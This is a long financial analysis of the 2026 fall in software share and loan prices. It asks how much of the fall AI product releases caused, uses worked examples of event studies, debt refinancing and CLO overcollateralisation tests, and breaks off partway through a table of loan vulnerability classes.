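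Large customers also change slowly. In Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026), Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said he did not expect them to leave their existing suppliers because of Cowork, since thousands of their employees were used to working with other products. The economist Anil Kashyap made a similar objection to the Citrini scenario in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. Delay would give software companies time to adapt, but in the valuation example, delay alone prevents less than a third of the loss in value.

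Established companies can use that time to add AI to their own products. Morgan Stanley named Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow as the companies best placed to do so, and reported that Salesforce's annual recurring revenue from AI had grown by 114%. That figure doesn't separate new revenue from revenue that replaced older subscriptions. Software companies could also charge for finished work instead of per user, although AI companies would be competing for the same work. Alex Rampell of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in software, estimated that this pricing change would let software companies compete for about $6 trillion of white-collar services, compared with roughly $350 billion of business software spending, according to Dubach.

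Goldman estimated that February's lower prices still implied revenue growth of 5 to 10% a year, which doesn't support Dubach's view that they implied the industry's extinction. Goldman did criticize investors for selling software companies too uniformly. It suggested checking, among other things, whether agents can bypass a product, whether its price depends on the number of users, and whether customers rely on it for approvals and compliance. By those tests, a simple tool with a per-user price is much more exposed than a security system or a company's main accounting records.

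Good quarterly results could not settle the argument quickly. Ben Snider, a Goldman strategist quoted in Yahoo Finance's *Goldman issues a blunt warning to beat-up software stock investors*, compared software with newspapers, whose shares fell an average of 95% between 2002 and 2009. Those shares stopped falling only when analysts stopped lowering their profit forecasts. Newspapers are an extreme case, but they show that a stock isn't necessarily a bargain after a large fall.

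### Could AI spending fail and AI still destroy software?

Vivek Arya's team at Bank of America, which covers chipmakers, objected on 3 February that investors were contradicting themselves. Shares in AI chipmakers were falling as if spending on AI would earn poor returns and could not last, while software shares were falling as if AI would be useful enough to make existing products obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once", the analysts wrote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense, BofA says*. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Software Shock* (2026) similarly asked why shares in chipmakers and the biggest investors in AI were falling if AI was about to take over the software industry.

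Share prices can consistently reflect both fears because investors don't know which outcome to expect. Suppose they think AI has an even chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, software companies lose 40% of their value and chipmakers gain 20%. If it disappoints, software companies lose nothing and chipmakers lose 60%. The average outcome is a 20% loss for each group, so both should fall today, even though neither outcome would hurt both groups.

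AI could also succeed as a technology and still be a poor investment. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition may push the price down towards the cost of running them. Customers would get cheap labour and cancel software seats, while the AI companies would earn little on what they had spent. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, argues more generally that the developer of a very productive technology may not capture the returns from it.

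Peterson also calculates the yearly revenue that would justify the prices investors paid for OpenAI in March 2026 and Anthropic in May. If investors require a 15% annual return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash, OpenAI would need about $1.32 trillion after ten years and Anthropic about $1.47 trillion. With a 10% return and 40% of revenue becoming free cash, the figures drop to $347 billion and $386 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May, so the company could take a lot of business from software companies and still fall short of even the $386 billion.

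On 20 February another Bank of America team, its European share strategists, warned of both risks. They said AI could "cannibalize existing profit pools" in software, insurance and wealth management, and that investors thought companies were spending too much on AI (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,' BofA says*).

Arya's argument works better as a defence of chipmakers, which is what he wrote it for. If agents took over office work on a large scale, they would need a great deal of computing power, so it would be odd for chip orders to collapse at the same time. But a chipmaker is paid when it sells the chips, whether or not the buyer ever earns the money back. Microsoft is exposed both as a heavy spender on AI computing and as a seller of office software by the seat.

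## How much of the fall was caused by AI product releases?

Many reports blamed the February rout on Anthropic's legal plug-in. The website Fintool counted about $830 billion of losses since the plug-in's release on 30 January. That figure appears to be Reuters' total, which also includes Microsoft's large loss the day before the release.

Accounts like this run together three claims that need different evidence:

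- **The plug-ins set off the selling of 3 February.** If so, investors should have heard about them shortly before, and the companies whose products most resemble them should have fallen first and furthest.
- **Fear of AI drove the longer decline.** In that case, companies that AI threatens should have done worse for months than similar companies that it doesn't.
- **AI had already damaged software companies.** Share prices can't settle this, because they reflect what investors expect. The evidence would be cancelled subscriptions, fewer users or lower prices.

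The plug-ins probably set off the selling on 3 February. But most of the decline came before them, and much of it seems to reflect an older and broader fear of AI. There was little sign in February that software companies had already lost much business to AI.

### The decline before the plug-ins

More than half of the S&P software index's fall between October and 4 February came before 28 January, and Microsoft's results accounted for some of the rest. The software ETF fell more on 29 January than on 3 February. So even if the plug-ins caused every loss after their release, they caused well under half of the fall up to 4 February.

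AI could still have caused the earlier losses. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* dates investors' worries about AI and legal publishers to the summer of 2025. Cowork had been out for three weeks before the worst day, and Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) blamed it for falling software shares as early as 18 January. But Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January, so it can't have started the trouble in the loan market if the investors cited by Lee (2026), in *CLO market dulled by software spillover*, are right that the downturn in software loans began on 9 January.

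By early February, according to Lee, loans to companies that investors thought AI might hurt had lost two to four cents on the dollar, while leveraged loans in general had lost a quarter of a cent at most. If investors had simply become less willing to hold risky loans, the two groups would have fallen by more similar amounts.

BIS also found that, from October 2025, shares in lending funds (BDCs) that lent heavily to software companies did about 5 percentage points worse than shares in those that lent them little. But Avalos and colleagues concluded in July that BDCs' shareholders had not priced software exposure differently, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the loan prices.

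### The trigger on 3 February

Anthropic announced the plug-ins on a Friday, the trade site Artificial Lawyer covered them on Monday morning, and the sharp selling began on Tuesday. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the announcement to Monday 2 February, which makes the reaction look faster than it was.

A delay of two trading days doesn't rule out the plug-ins as a cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses had circulated, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Nvidia fell 17% in those days. But if we allow for delays, we could blame almost any fall in software shares on a recent release. Anthropic says it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's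 Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026).

The size of each company's loss is better evidence of the cause than the timing. RELX, Thomson Reuters, LegalZoom and Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of legal information, lost between 13% and 20%. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reports that Docusign, Salesforce and Adobe lost 7% to 11%. The Nasdaq 100 lost 1.6%. Losses were smaller for businesses further from legal work, and it is hard to think of other news that would have produced that pattern.

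Some shares also rose on AI product news. When Anthropic announced links to other companies' products on 24 February, Thomson Reuters rose 11.8% and FactSet 6.3%, compared with 2.4% for the software ETF, according to Fintool.

AI product releases explain some of the falls on 3 February less well. interactive investor's *AI software sell-off* points out that London Stock Exchange Group's shares fell steeply although its business did not overlap with Anthropic's tool. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argues that LegalZoom has little in common with the legal publishers, and that investors were probably selling a whole sector instead of choosing carefully.

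The start-ups Harvey and Legora had been selling AI for lawyers long before Anthropic's plug-in, as Reinicke and colleagues reported. Unlike them, Anthropic makes its own models, so it could compete with both the publishers and the start-ups. Indyk and Masoni, reporting for Reuters that day, called the plug-in "one catalyst", which seems about right.

### Other explanations

Software shares had been expensive. During the pandemic, the software ETF's price reached 51 times its companies' earnings, nearly twice the ratio for the S&P 500, according to the investment firm Digitalis. Expensive shares have further to fall when investors lower their expectations, but a high price doesn't determine when that happens. Software had also already lost its premium over other technology shares by the end of 2025.

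Investors were also moving out of large American technology companies and into banks, energy, industrial companies and smaller firms, according to BIS's March review. Software would probably have lost some value from this shift even without new AI products. But the selling on 3 February started in London, with data and information companies. Investors had long considered these companies fairly safe from disruption, according to City AM's *Anthropic’s new AI legal tool wipes billions off European data stocks*.

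Company results explain some of January's losses, particularly at Microsoft, SAP and ServiceNow. Software companies had also beaten revenue forecasts less often that season than technology companies as a whole. But this weakness was steady, and it does not explain why legal publishers' shares in particular fell suddenly. Alphabet's spending plans and the poor jobs figures moved markets on 5 February, two days after the selling began, so they could not have started it.

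Falling prices can also cause further selling. BIS describes how this happened in silver, which lost nearly 30% in one day in late January. Funds that used borrowing to multiply silver's daily gains had to sell as the price fell, and exchanges demanded more collateral from other traders, who then also had to sell.

There is less evidence for software. Hedge funds were cutting their software holdings quickly at the time, but they could have been responding to the same news. The data company S3 Partners estimated that short sellers had made about $24 billion on paper from the sector's fall, according to Tiger Brokers. These gains don't show that short selling pushed prices down. Short sellers also have to buy shares to collect their profits, which supports the price.

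### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They first work out how the share normally moves with a benchmark, such as a market index, using a period before the news. For share i on day t, the part of the return that the benchmark doesn't explain is:

abnormal return = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

Rᵢₜ is the share's actual return and Rₘₜ is the benchmark's. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the benchmark, and alpha (α) is its average daily return when the benchmark doesn't move. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days.

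Suppose a listed payroll-software company has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.2:

| Day | Benchmark | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.7% | −0.5% |
| Day of the news | −2.0% | −2.4% | −7.4% | −5.0% |
| After the news | +1.0% | +1.2% | +0.2% | −1.0% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −6.5%, but the calculation doesn't show whether one piece of news or several caused it. Taboga warns that other news can offset the effect of an AI release as well as add to it, so the effect may have been larger than the share's total fall.

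The benchmark matters too. If it consists of other software companies, the method removes any loss that the whole sector shared.

### What the studies found

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) applied this method to 31 companies and three events. On 27 January Anthropic held a webinar about using Claude Code in IT services. On 24 February investors were digesting the news that Claude Code could help modernise COBOL, and on 5 March Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs.

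Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or replacing old computer systems. Another 16 are banks, insurers and payments companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven, including Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, formed the benchmark, so their average is zero by construction. Gong estimated normal returns from roughly the 120th to the 20th trading day before each event. These are the average cumulative abnormal returns from the day before each event to the day after, with standard errors in brackets:

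| Event | IT services companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | −2.2% (0.5) | −1.0% (0.6) |
| 24 February | −6.4% (1.4) | −2.6% (0.6) |
| 5 March | 0.0% (0.7) | −3.1% (0.5) |

The February result fits the idea that investors sold the companies whose work Claude Code might replace. As a robustness check, Gong repeated the analysis over different periods. Over seven days, the IT services companies lost 7.6% and the financial companies 4.8%. Over 24 and 25 February alone, the IT services companies lost 0.9% and the financial companies gained 0.3%.

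Gong considers the overall pattern stable, but 5.5 of the 6.4 percentage points came on 23 February, judging by the difference between the two-day and three-day figures. IBM fell 13% that day after Anthropic's COBOL announcement, and its fall alone lowered the unadjusted eight-company average by about 1.6 points. But 23 February was also the first trading day after the Citrini post, and investors were worried about tariffs. American Express and Capital One, both in Gong's financial group, fell steeply that day.

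Other parts of the study are also inconclusive. Gong scored companies by how often their official filings mentioned terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe", and found no clear tendency for the shares of higher-scoring companies to fall further. The period behind the March result overlaps with the outbreak of conflict in the Middle East. The eight companies were also reacting to the same few days of news, so they are not independent tests, and the standard errors probably understate the uncertainty.

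Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and it does not test 3 February. It would be a poor test of that day anyway, because its benchmark contains several of the companies investors were selling.

In *The Gross Margin Paradox*, Sharma (2026) studies the plug-in release using 135 SaaS companies in 18 countries. Their shares did 21.3% worse than normal on average, with daily returns compounded rather than added.

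On the day of the shock, a company's market beta best explained its loss. This looks more like investors selling risky shares in general than judging which products a plug-in could replace. Over five days, gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, mattered more. Investors usually see a high margin as a strength, but Sharma suggests it may have marked companies whose value lay mostly in software that AI could copy.

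Over thirty days, the companies' debts mattered. But the longer the period, the less of the loss can be attributed to the plug-ins. Within thirty days of the plug-ins' release, investors also had to take into account Claude Opus 4.6, the Citrini post and the COBOL announcement.

Research suggests that AI affects share prices between releases as well as around them. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that offers hundreds of models. They ranked listed companies by exposure, meaning how closely their shares had moved with that growth. From January 2024 to April 2026, the fifth of companies with the highest exposure went on to outperform the fifth with the lowest by 0.60% a week.

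Around major releases from the leading AI developers, the gap was 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Excluding the weeks of those releases reduced the average weekly gap to 0.34%. This is consistent with a slow change in investors' views that releases sometimes speed up.

But the study covers the whole stock market, and healthcare and non-durable consumer goods had the most negative exposure, so it can't show how much of software's fall came from AI. Its data also come from OpenRouter, whose customers probably include an unusually large share of developers. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that the effect on returns depended on the type of AI risk in the news, but it uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, before the selloff.

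### Had AI already damaged software companies?

The missed revenue forecasts could be an early sign of damage, but cautious customers or overoptimistic analysts could also explain them. The consultancy Bain gives more direct evidence, saying that some software suppliers were reporting slower growth in user numbers as their customers became more efficient. User numbers at those suppliers were still growing, however, and analysts were raising their profit forecasts for the sector when the shares fell.

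The evidence was still mixed in October 2026. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, found that purchased software's share of American investment had grown, as had installations of the commercial products they tracked. Yet 32% of respondents to a survey of organisations said theirs had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The answers don't show how much money was involved or how well the homemade tools worked. Skipped purchases also don't appear as cancellations, so a supplier could keep nearly all its existing customers and still lose future sales to AI.

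## How did the selling reach software loans and bonds?

Few software borrowers were in default when their debt fell in price. The default rate across American leveraged loans was 1.29% in January 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Distressed Credit Market Continues to Reflect Pressures from Leveraged Loans, High-Yield Bonds* (2026). But lower company values left lenders with less protection, and many borrowers would need new loans within a few years.

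### Why lenders lost money too

Suppose a company is worth 100 and owes 40. If its value falls to 70, its debt rises from 40% to 57% of its value. If its value falls to 50, the debt is 80% of it. A further fall of one fifth would wipe out the owners, and the lenders would lose money on any fall beyond that.

If lenders could be sure the company would stay at 50, they could still expect full repayment. But suppose that by the time the loan falls due, the company's value will have either risen or fallen by half, with equal chances. Ignoring interest, this is what the lenders can expect:

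| Value today | Debt as a share of value | Value when the loan falls due | Lenders receive | Average per dollar owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 150 or 50 | 40 or 40 | 100 cents |
| 70 | 57% | 105 or 35 | 40 or 35 | 94 cents |
| 50 | 80% | 75 or 25 | 40 or 25 | 81 cents |

The first fall in value is 30, and the lenders lose about 6 cents on the dollar. The second is only 20, but the lenders lose about twice as much because the owners have so little equity left to absorb it.

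For the same reason, the selloff had little effect on the debt of companies that had borrowed little. Intuit's shares had fallen about 32% for the year by mid-March. The spread on its bond due in 2033 was still about the same as when it issued the bond in 2023, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Debt investors offloading exposure to software companies is latest sign of pain*. If a company worth 100 owes 5 and loses a third of its value, its debt rises from 5% of its value to less than 8%.

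Companies that private equity firms bought in 2021 have much more debt. Ludovic Walter of Sona Asset Management told Wang in *Portfolio Analytics Wrap* that buyers had paid up to 15 to 20 times EBITDA for some of them. Their debt might be 6 to 7 times reported earnings, but in some cases it was 8 to 9 times their cash earnings.

The gap comes from "addbacks", such as future cost savings that a company counts as if it had already made them. S&P Global Ratings found that addbacks averaged about 35% of the EBITDA that technology companies presented to lenders over the past ten years, compared with about 25% in other sectors. If addbacks made up 35% of the $150 million reported by Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company, it would really earn about $98 million and have to pay $92 million of that in interest.

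### Why distant revenue matters to today's lenders

A software company with a loan due in 2029 will probably repay it by taking out a new one, and the new lender will care about software revenue in 2035. The current lender therefore has reason to care about it too.

Suppose new lenders are again willing to lend 40% of a company's value. If the value has fallen from 100 to 70, they will lend 28, and the company has to find another 12 to repay its debt of 40. If the value has fallen to 50, it has to find 20. The owners could put in more money, or the existing lenders could agree to wait, probably for more interest. Otherwise the company defaults, even if it has never missed an interest payment.

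Software loans fall due earlier than most loans. Morgan Stanley estimated that 30% were due by 2028, compared with 22% for the whole loan market, Siddarth S reported. An analyst at the rating agency Fitch told Tracy and Azhar of Reuters that only 0.5% of software loans fell due in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Struta (2026) gives a much larger amount for 2026, $80 billion, and another $386 billion for 2028 and 2029. But Struta used S&P Global's sample of loans for software acquisitions, which totals $657 billion, nearly three times Morgan Stanley's estimate for all software loans in the American market.

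The loans due in 2028 are the most worrying. By early March, about a third of them were trading at around 80 cents on the dollar or less, according to Wang.

Some companies with debt due sooner were already having trouble. Sophos, a security company that Thoma Bravo owns, has a loan due in March 2027. Several private credit firms declined to provide $2.5 billion to refinance it, even at a much higher yield, Octus reported. Thoma Bravo then began talks with the existing lenders about extending the $2.1 billion that Sophos still owed. At Perforce, which makes tools for programmers, the main loan had fallen to distressed levels by 18 February. PitchBook doubted in its *Software News and Commentary* that the company could refinance its second-lien loan due in 2027.

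### How far did prices fall?

Loan prices were falling before Anthropic announced its plug-ins. In late January, a loan to the data-management company Cloudera lost 7 cents on the dollar in one week, according to *AI boom triggers software loan meltdown*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in The Star.

In the four weeks to 4 February, $17.7 billion of American technology loans became distressed, bringing the total in a Bloomberg index to about $46.9 billion, most of it owed by SaaS companies, according to Bloomberg's *Distressed Software Loans Swell by $18 Billion in Span of Weeks* (2026). PitchBook's count is lower because it covers only software loans. PitchBook found a record $25 billion of them trading below 80 cents on the dollar in the Morningstar LSTA index, Crowdfund Insider reported in February.

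Distress increased further in February. According to Bloomberg's *DISTRESS WATCH* (2026), distressed loans in the Bloomberg US Leveraged Loan Index, which covers all industries, rose from $118.1 billion at the end of January to $144.4 billion at the end of February. They passed 10% of the index's total for the first time in nearly three years. Among technology loans, the distressed share rose from 14.7% to 22%.

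Morningstar's *Leveraged Loan Liquidity* (2026) reports that software loans in the Morningstar LSTA index lost 4.17% in February, while the whole index lost 0.78% in its worst month since September 2022. *March Wrap* (Lukatsky, 2026) reports that software loans had lost about 7% in 2026 by the end of February. They must therefore have lost about 3% in January, almost all of it before the plug-ins came out.

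| Measure | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software loans in the Morningstar LSTA index, return | February | −4.17% | Morningstar |
| Software and services loans in the same index | Mid-January to early March | −7.76% | Wang |
| All loans in the same index | Mid-January to early March | −1.85% | Wang |
| Software loans in S&P Global's data, median bid | February to mid-March | 92.2 to 86 cents | Struta |
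| Software loans in the Morningstar LSTA index, return | March | +1.26% | Lukatsky |

Software and services loans made up 15.89% of the Morningstar index by Wang's figures, so they caused about two thirds of its loss between mid-January and early March. The other loans lost about 0.7%. A 7.76% loss on Morgan Stanley's estimate of $235 billion would be about $18 billion.

The fall in S&P's median bid, the middle price that dealers offered to pay, is hard to reconcile with Morningstar's gain in March. If the 92.2 cents dates from early February, most of the drop may have come before March. The median also counts every loan equally, while the index gives large loans more weight. A median of 86 cents means that at least half of the loans were below 90 cents, yet only $130 billion of S&P's $657 billion, a fifth, traded below 90. Unless the two figures cover different loans, small loans had fallen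 much further than large ones, and 86 cents exaggerates the loss on the average dollar.

In March's uneven recovery, loans to stronger borrowers rose, while the share of distressed loans in the whole index also rose slightly. War in the Middle East was also affecting prices by then. Software loans were down 5.85% for the year at the end of March and 6.3% by 30 June, according to Morningstar's *New Indexes Reveal the Impact of Software on US Leveraged Loans* (2026).

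### What a price of 86 cents means

Suppose an investor pays 86 cents per dollar for a loan that has four years left and pays 9% interest once a year. If the borrower repays in full, the investor's yearly yield y is the rate that makes the future payments worth 86 today:

86 = 9/(1 + y) + 9/(1 + y)² + 9/(1 + y)³ + 109/(1 + y)⁴

The answer is about 13.8%. At February's price of 92.2 cents, it would have been about 11.5%.

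Nobody will want to lend Quillmere new money at 9% if they can buy its old loan for 86 cents on the dollar and earn 13.8%. If Quillmere had to refinance its $800 million loan at 13.8%, the annual interest would rise from $72 million to $110 million. Including the $20 million of interest on its bonds, it would pay $130 million a year out of earnings of $150 million.

An investor earns 13.8% only if the borrower repays everything. If a sound loan is worth 100 cents and a failing one is worth 60, a loan with a 35% chance of failure, or about 10% a year for four years, is worth 86 cents on average. Buyers also want extra return for taking a risk, so those paying 86 probably expected a lower chance of failure. Even so, the price allowed for many more defaults than had occurred. Morgan Stanley expected loan prices to remain volatile but thought a sudden rise in defaults was unlikely in the near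 term.

### Who was selling, and who was buying?

A manager who wants to sell many loans at once can send dealers a list and ask for offers, which traders call a BWIC ("bids wanted in competition"). Scott Macklin of the asset manager Obra Capital told Bloomberg in January that the number of these lists was unusually high. Some large liquidations also took place on Octaura, an electronic platform for trading loans, according to *Software loans face further declines as AI fears persist* (Fu, 2026).

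Loan investors already had many repricings to consider when the lists arrived. January was a record month for repricings in Europe and a very busy one in the United States. In a repricing, a company asks its lenders to accept a lower spread on an existing loan, and they may agree if they have nowhere better to invest the money.

The largest and most easily traded loans were among the first to fall, according to Sinjin Bowron of Beach Point Capital, another asset manager. More investors hold these loans and more dealers quote prices for them, so a fund that wants to cut its software holdings quickly tends to sell them first. An early fall in price therefore does not necessarily mean that the borrower was weaker than a smaller company whose loan hardly traded.

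There were few buyers. By mid-March, even CLO managers were selling more software loans than they bought, a Morgan Stanley analyst told Reuters (via BNN Bloomberg). Many were still going through their holdings to decide which companies AI threatened. Large private lenders, who might have bought some of the loans, were dealing with withdrawals from their own funds.

Most sales were of better loans at modest discounts. Debt from Dayforce and Citrix was among the software debt that sold for 89 to 98 cents on the dollar in late February and early March. Quoted prices for the weakest loans may therefore be based on few sales.

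The three companies below had different problems:

- **Cornerstone OnDemand** sells software for training and managing staff. Its main loan fell by 8 to 10 cents in the selling around early February, according to Octus' *Software Sell-Off on AI Disruption Is Indiscriminate, Before Defensive Business Models Emerge*. Investors worried that its products would become easier to copy and that its debt left it little money to respond. By late March, two of its loans from 2021 were trading below 80 cents.
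- **ION Platform** sells trading and treasury software to financial firms and other companies. Its loans fell from around 98 cents to the mid-80s. Octus considered its software essential to customers, but the company had a lot of debt, weak growth and a financial plan that relied heavily on future cost savings.
- **SonicWall**, a security company, had reported a fall of about 15% in revenue. Moody's cut its credit rating from B3 to Caa2, and a group of lenders hired lawyers and financial advisers. Short sellers had earlier bet against it because of AI, but its lenders were also reacting to an actual loss of business.

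### Postponed deals

Banks often promise to finance a takeover before they have found investors for the loan. If investors won't buy it on acceptable terms, the banks have to provide the money themselves. A group led by Deutsche Bank had to do this in the first week of February, according to Octus' *Americas Leveraged Finance Weekly*. The group had arranged a $1.2 billion loan for Conga, another Thoma Bravo company, to merge with part of the software company Pros. The banks offered changes to the terms, but too few investors wanted the loan.

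Only 14 loan deals came to the American market that week, after a very strong January. Technology's share of new loans fell from 12% in January to 3.8% in February, according to Wang's figures. ION Analytics' *AI disruption fears and Middle East-driven macro volatility weigh on loan* describes the market as effectively shut in February to borrowers that AI might affect. ION Analytics is itself part of the ION Platform, whose loans had fallen.

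Many of the postponed deals were optional. The European company Team.blue had wanted to extend a €1.35 billion loan that wasn't due until September 2029 and to lower the interest on a separate $771 million loan. By waiting, it gave up cheaper debt but did not risk default. Lee reported that Dedalus, a German maker of healthcare software, also halted a repricing.

A market that stayed shut until 2027 or 2028 would be much more serious. Bankers told Tracy and Azhar that software companies would probably have to pay more to borrow when they returned to the market. Lenders might also insist on maintenance covenants, which require a company to keep its debt below a set multiple of earnings. These covenants let lenders step in before a borrower runs out of cash, but a fairly small fall in profit could also push a company into negotiations with its lenders.

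### Why high-yield bonds fell less

Companies with credit ratings below investment grade issue high-yield bonds, or junk bonds, and leveraged loans usually go to such companies too. Some software companies' bonds fell along with their loans. In late January, prices dropped for bonds from Rackspace, a cloud computing company, and CDK Global, which makes software for car dealerships.

The high-yield market as a whole hardly moved. On 17 February its average spread was 2.98 percentage points, 0.09 points higher than at the start of the month, according to MetLife, whose investment arm manages loans and bonds. Technology companies had overtaken communications companies as the sector with the widest spreads in the index. BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) also found that leveraged loan spreads rose notably by early March while high-yield spreads stayed low.

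The selloff affected high-yield bonds less than leveraged loans, mainly because the bond market contains less software debt. According to Fitch, technology companies owed 17% of leveraged loans, or $260 billion, but only 6% of high-yield bonds, or $60 billion. Software companies owed 60% of the technology loans and 70% of the technology bonds, so software was about 10% of the loan market and 4% of the bond market. A 7.76% loss on software debt would reduce the value of all leveraged loans by about 0.8% and of all high-yield bonds by about 0.3%.

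Falling interest rates also helped bonds. Most bonds pay a fixed rate, so they become more valuable when market rates fall, while floating-rate loans pay less interest. The average high-yield bond's yield was unchanged between the start of February and the 17th even though its spread rose slightly, so government bond yields must have fallen by about the same amount.

Even for loans, the damage was mostly confined to software. The Federal Reserve attributed the rise in the average leveraged loan spread to the large number of software borrowers. In April that spread was still below its median since 2009.

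### Was the selling indiscriminate?

Pratik Gupta, who leads CLO research at Bank of America, said in January that investors were selling loans made to companies that AI was unlikely to affect. Bowron thought investors were ignoring company results, since many borrowers were still gaining customers and their products could take years to replace. MetLife called the volatility excessive and reported that even "defensive names" had fallen.

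MetLife cites a drop in the share of the Morningstar index trading at or above face value, from 67% in mid-January to 30% on 22 February. Software is only about an eighth of the index, so many other loans must have fallen below face value too. But this measure exaggerates the damage, because a loan that slips from 100.1 cents on the dollar to 99.9 counts as much as one that falls to 80.

Much of the evidence in Octus's mid-February analysis suggests that the selling was selective, although Octus called it indiscriminate in the title. The losses were concentrated in companies that do routine work by fixed rules, such as capturing documents or answering customers' calls. Loans to the call-centre company Foundever traded in the 30s, although it had enough cash and no debt due soon. Finastra's debt traded in the low 90s despite disappointing results at the company, which makes software for banks.

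Investors also distinguished between industries. Loans to Consilio and Epiq, which provide legal services, fell in price after Anthropic released its legal plug-in. Debt from the chemical companies Tronox and Chemours rallied in the same month, and Octus' sources linked the recovery in such sectors to the software selloff.

Loans that Bank of America considered at risk from AI averaged 86.4 cents on the dollar in early March, compared with about 89 for software loans in general. The general average presumably includes many of the at-risk loans, so the price gap between them and safer software loans was probably wider than 2.6 cents.

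Heavy debt, as well as AI exposure, separated the losers from the rest. Ari Lefkovits of Delos Capital, who has advised companies on restructurings, said that many buyouts from about five years earlier had assumed growth that never came, and that the companies then had to pay higher interest rates. "The businesses aren't broken," he said, but their debts were too heavy. When a company is already in that position, a modest threat from AI can do its lenders real harm. In *Software at a Crossroads* (2026), PitchBook expects lenders to cope if AI merely slows a borrower's growth, but sees a material risk if revenue starts to shrink, because earnings fall while the debt stays the same.

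The selling was most indiscriminate in late January, when managers sold whatever they could sell easily. By March, prices varied too much to call the selling indiscriminate, though investors seem to have been judging companies by their debt as much as by their exposure to AI.

Some analysts thought prices had not fallen far enough. Matthew Mish, head of credit strategy at UBS, expected AI risk to increasingly affect debt prices until early 2027, especially for weaker American companies that needed to refinance. Investors who sold by industry label may also have missed some of the risk, because funds label software companies inconsistently. In mid-February, Davies (2026) wrote in *AI May Trigger a Singularity in Software Debt* that investors in loans and private credit were "still playing catch-up".

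## What did falling software loans do to CLOs?

Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) own most American leveraged loans, so they held much of the software debt that lost value in early 2026. The lower prices did not force them to sell. Downgrades are a bigger danger to a CLO because they can cut off its owners' income even while every borrower is still paying.

### How a CLO divides its income

Suppose a CLO owns loans with a face value of $500 million, including $4 million of the loan to Quillmere, the imaginary payroll-software company. The CLO paid for the loans by selling $410 million of bonds and raising the rest from its owners, whose stake is called the equity. Most real CLOs borrow a larger share.

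If the loans pay 8%, the CLO collects $40 million a year. Each quarter it pays its fees, then the interest on its AAA bonds, then the interest on each lower rank in turn, usually down to BB or B. If fees are $2.5 million a year and the bonds pay an average of 6%, the owners get the remaining $12.9 million, or about $3.2 million a quarter. When borrowers default, the owners lose income first and the AAA bondholders last.

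A CLO's investors can't withdraw their money early. Anyone who wants to leave must sell their bonds to someone else, so the CLO never needs to raise cash for withdrawals. In its main financial test, most loans count at face value, whatever their price. If software loans make up 16% of a $500 million pool and lose 7 cents on the dollar, their market value falls by $5.6 million, but the test result doesn't change.

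### How downgrades cut off the owners' cash

That test, the overcollateralisation test, compares the loans with the bonds:

ratio = 500/410 = 122.0%

Suppose the CLO's contract requires at least 121%. Real CLOs have several of these tests for different ranks of bonds, and the test for the most junior rank usually fails first.

The contract also limits how much a CLO can count at face value in loans rated CCC+ or lower, which rating agencies consider at real risk of default. The limit is typically 7.5% of the pool, or $37.5 million here. The CLO may hold more, but it must count the excess at market price, usually starting with the lowest-priced loans. About half of software loans are rated B- or lower, so a one-notch downgrade would put many of them in this group.

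If downgrades raise the CCC loans to 12.5% of the pool, or $62.5 million, the excess is $25 million. At 75 cents on the dollar, it counts as $18.75 million:

ratio = (475 + 18.75)/410 = 120.4%

The CLO now fails its test and has to use cash meant for its owners to repay its top-ranked bonds. Getting back to 121% requires repaying about $1.9 million, or 60% of the owners' quarterly income. The owners get some benefit from the repayment because it reduces the CLO's debt.

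Market prices do matter to a CLO that is already over the limit. If the price of the excess loans fell from 75 cents on the dollar to 65, the ratio would drop to 119.8% without another downgrade. Falling prices can also spread trouble between CLOs. If many managers sell a loan because they expect a downgrade, its price falls, and it may then count for less at the CLOs that kept it.

### Which software loans did AI threaten most?

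Li and colleagues at London Stock Exchange Group's analytics business studied 633 companies in March, using their broad definition of software. Software loans held by CLOs lost more than 7 cents on the dollar between early January and the end of February, while all CLO loans lost about 2 cents.

They sorted the companies into three groups by how hard their products would be to replace. The least vulnerable companies provide core systems, such as BMC's software for managing mainframes. Companies in the middle group sell workflow software and services in which AI could do some of the tasks, such as Solera, which serves car insurers, repair shops and dealers. The most vulnerable companies sell tools that AI or a competitor could easily copy.

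| Class | Companies | Loans in CLOs | Share rated CCC or lower | Price in early January | Price at end of February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core systems | 123 | $54 billion (33%) | 9% | 95.9 cents | 89.1 cents |
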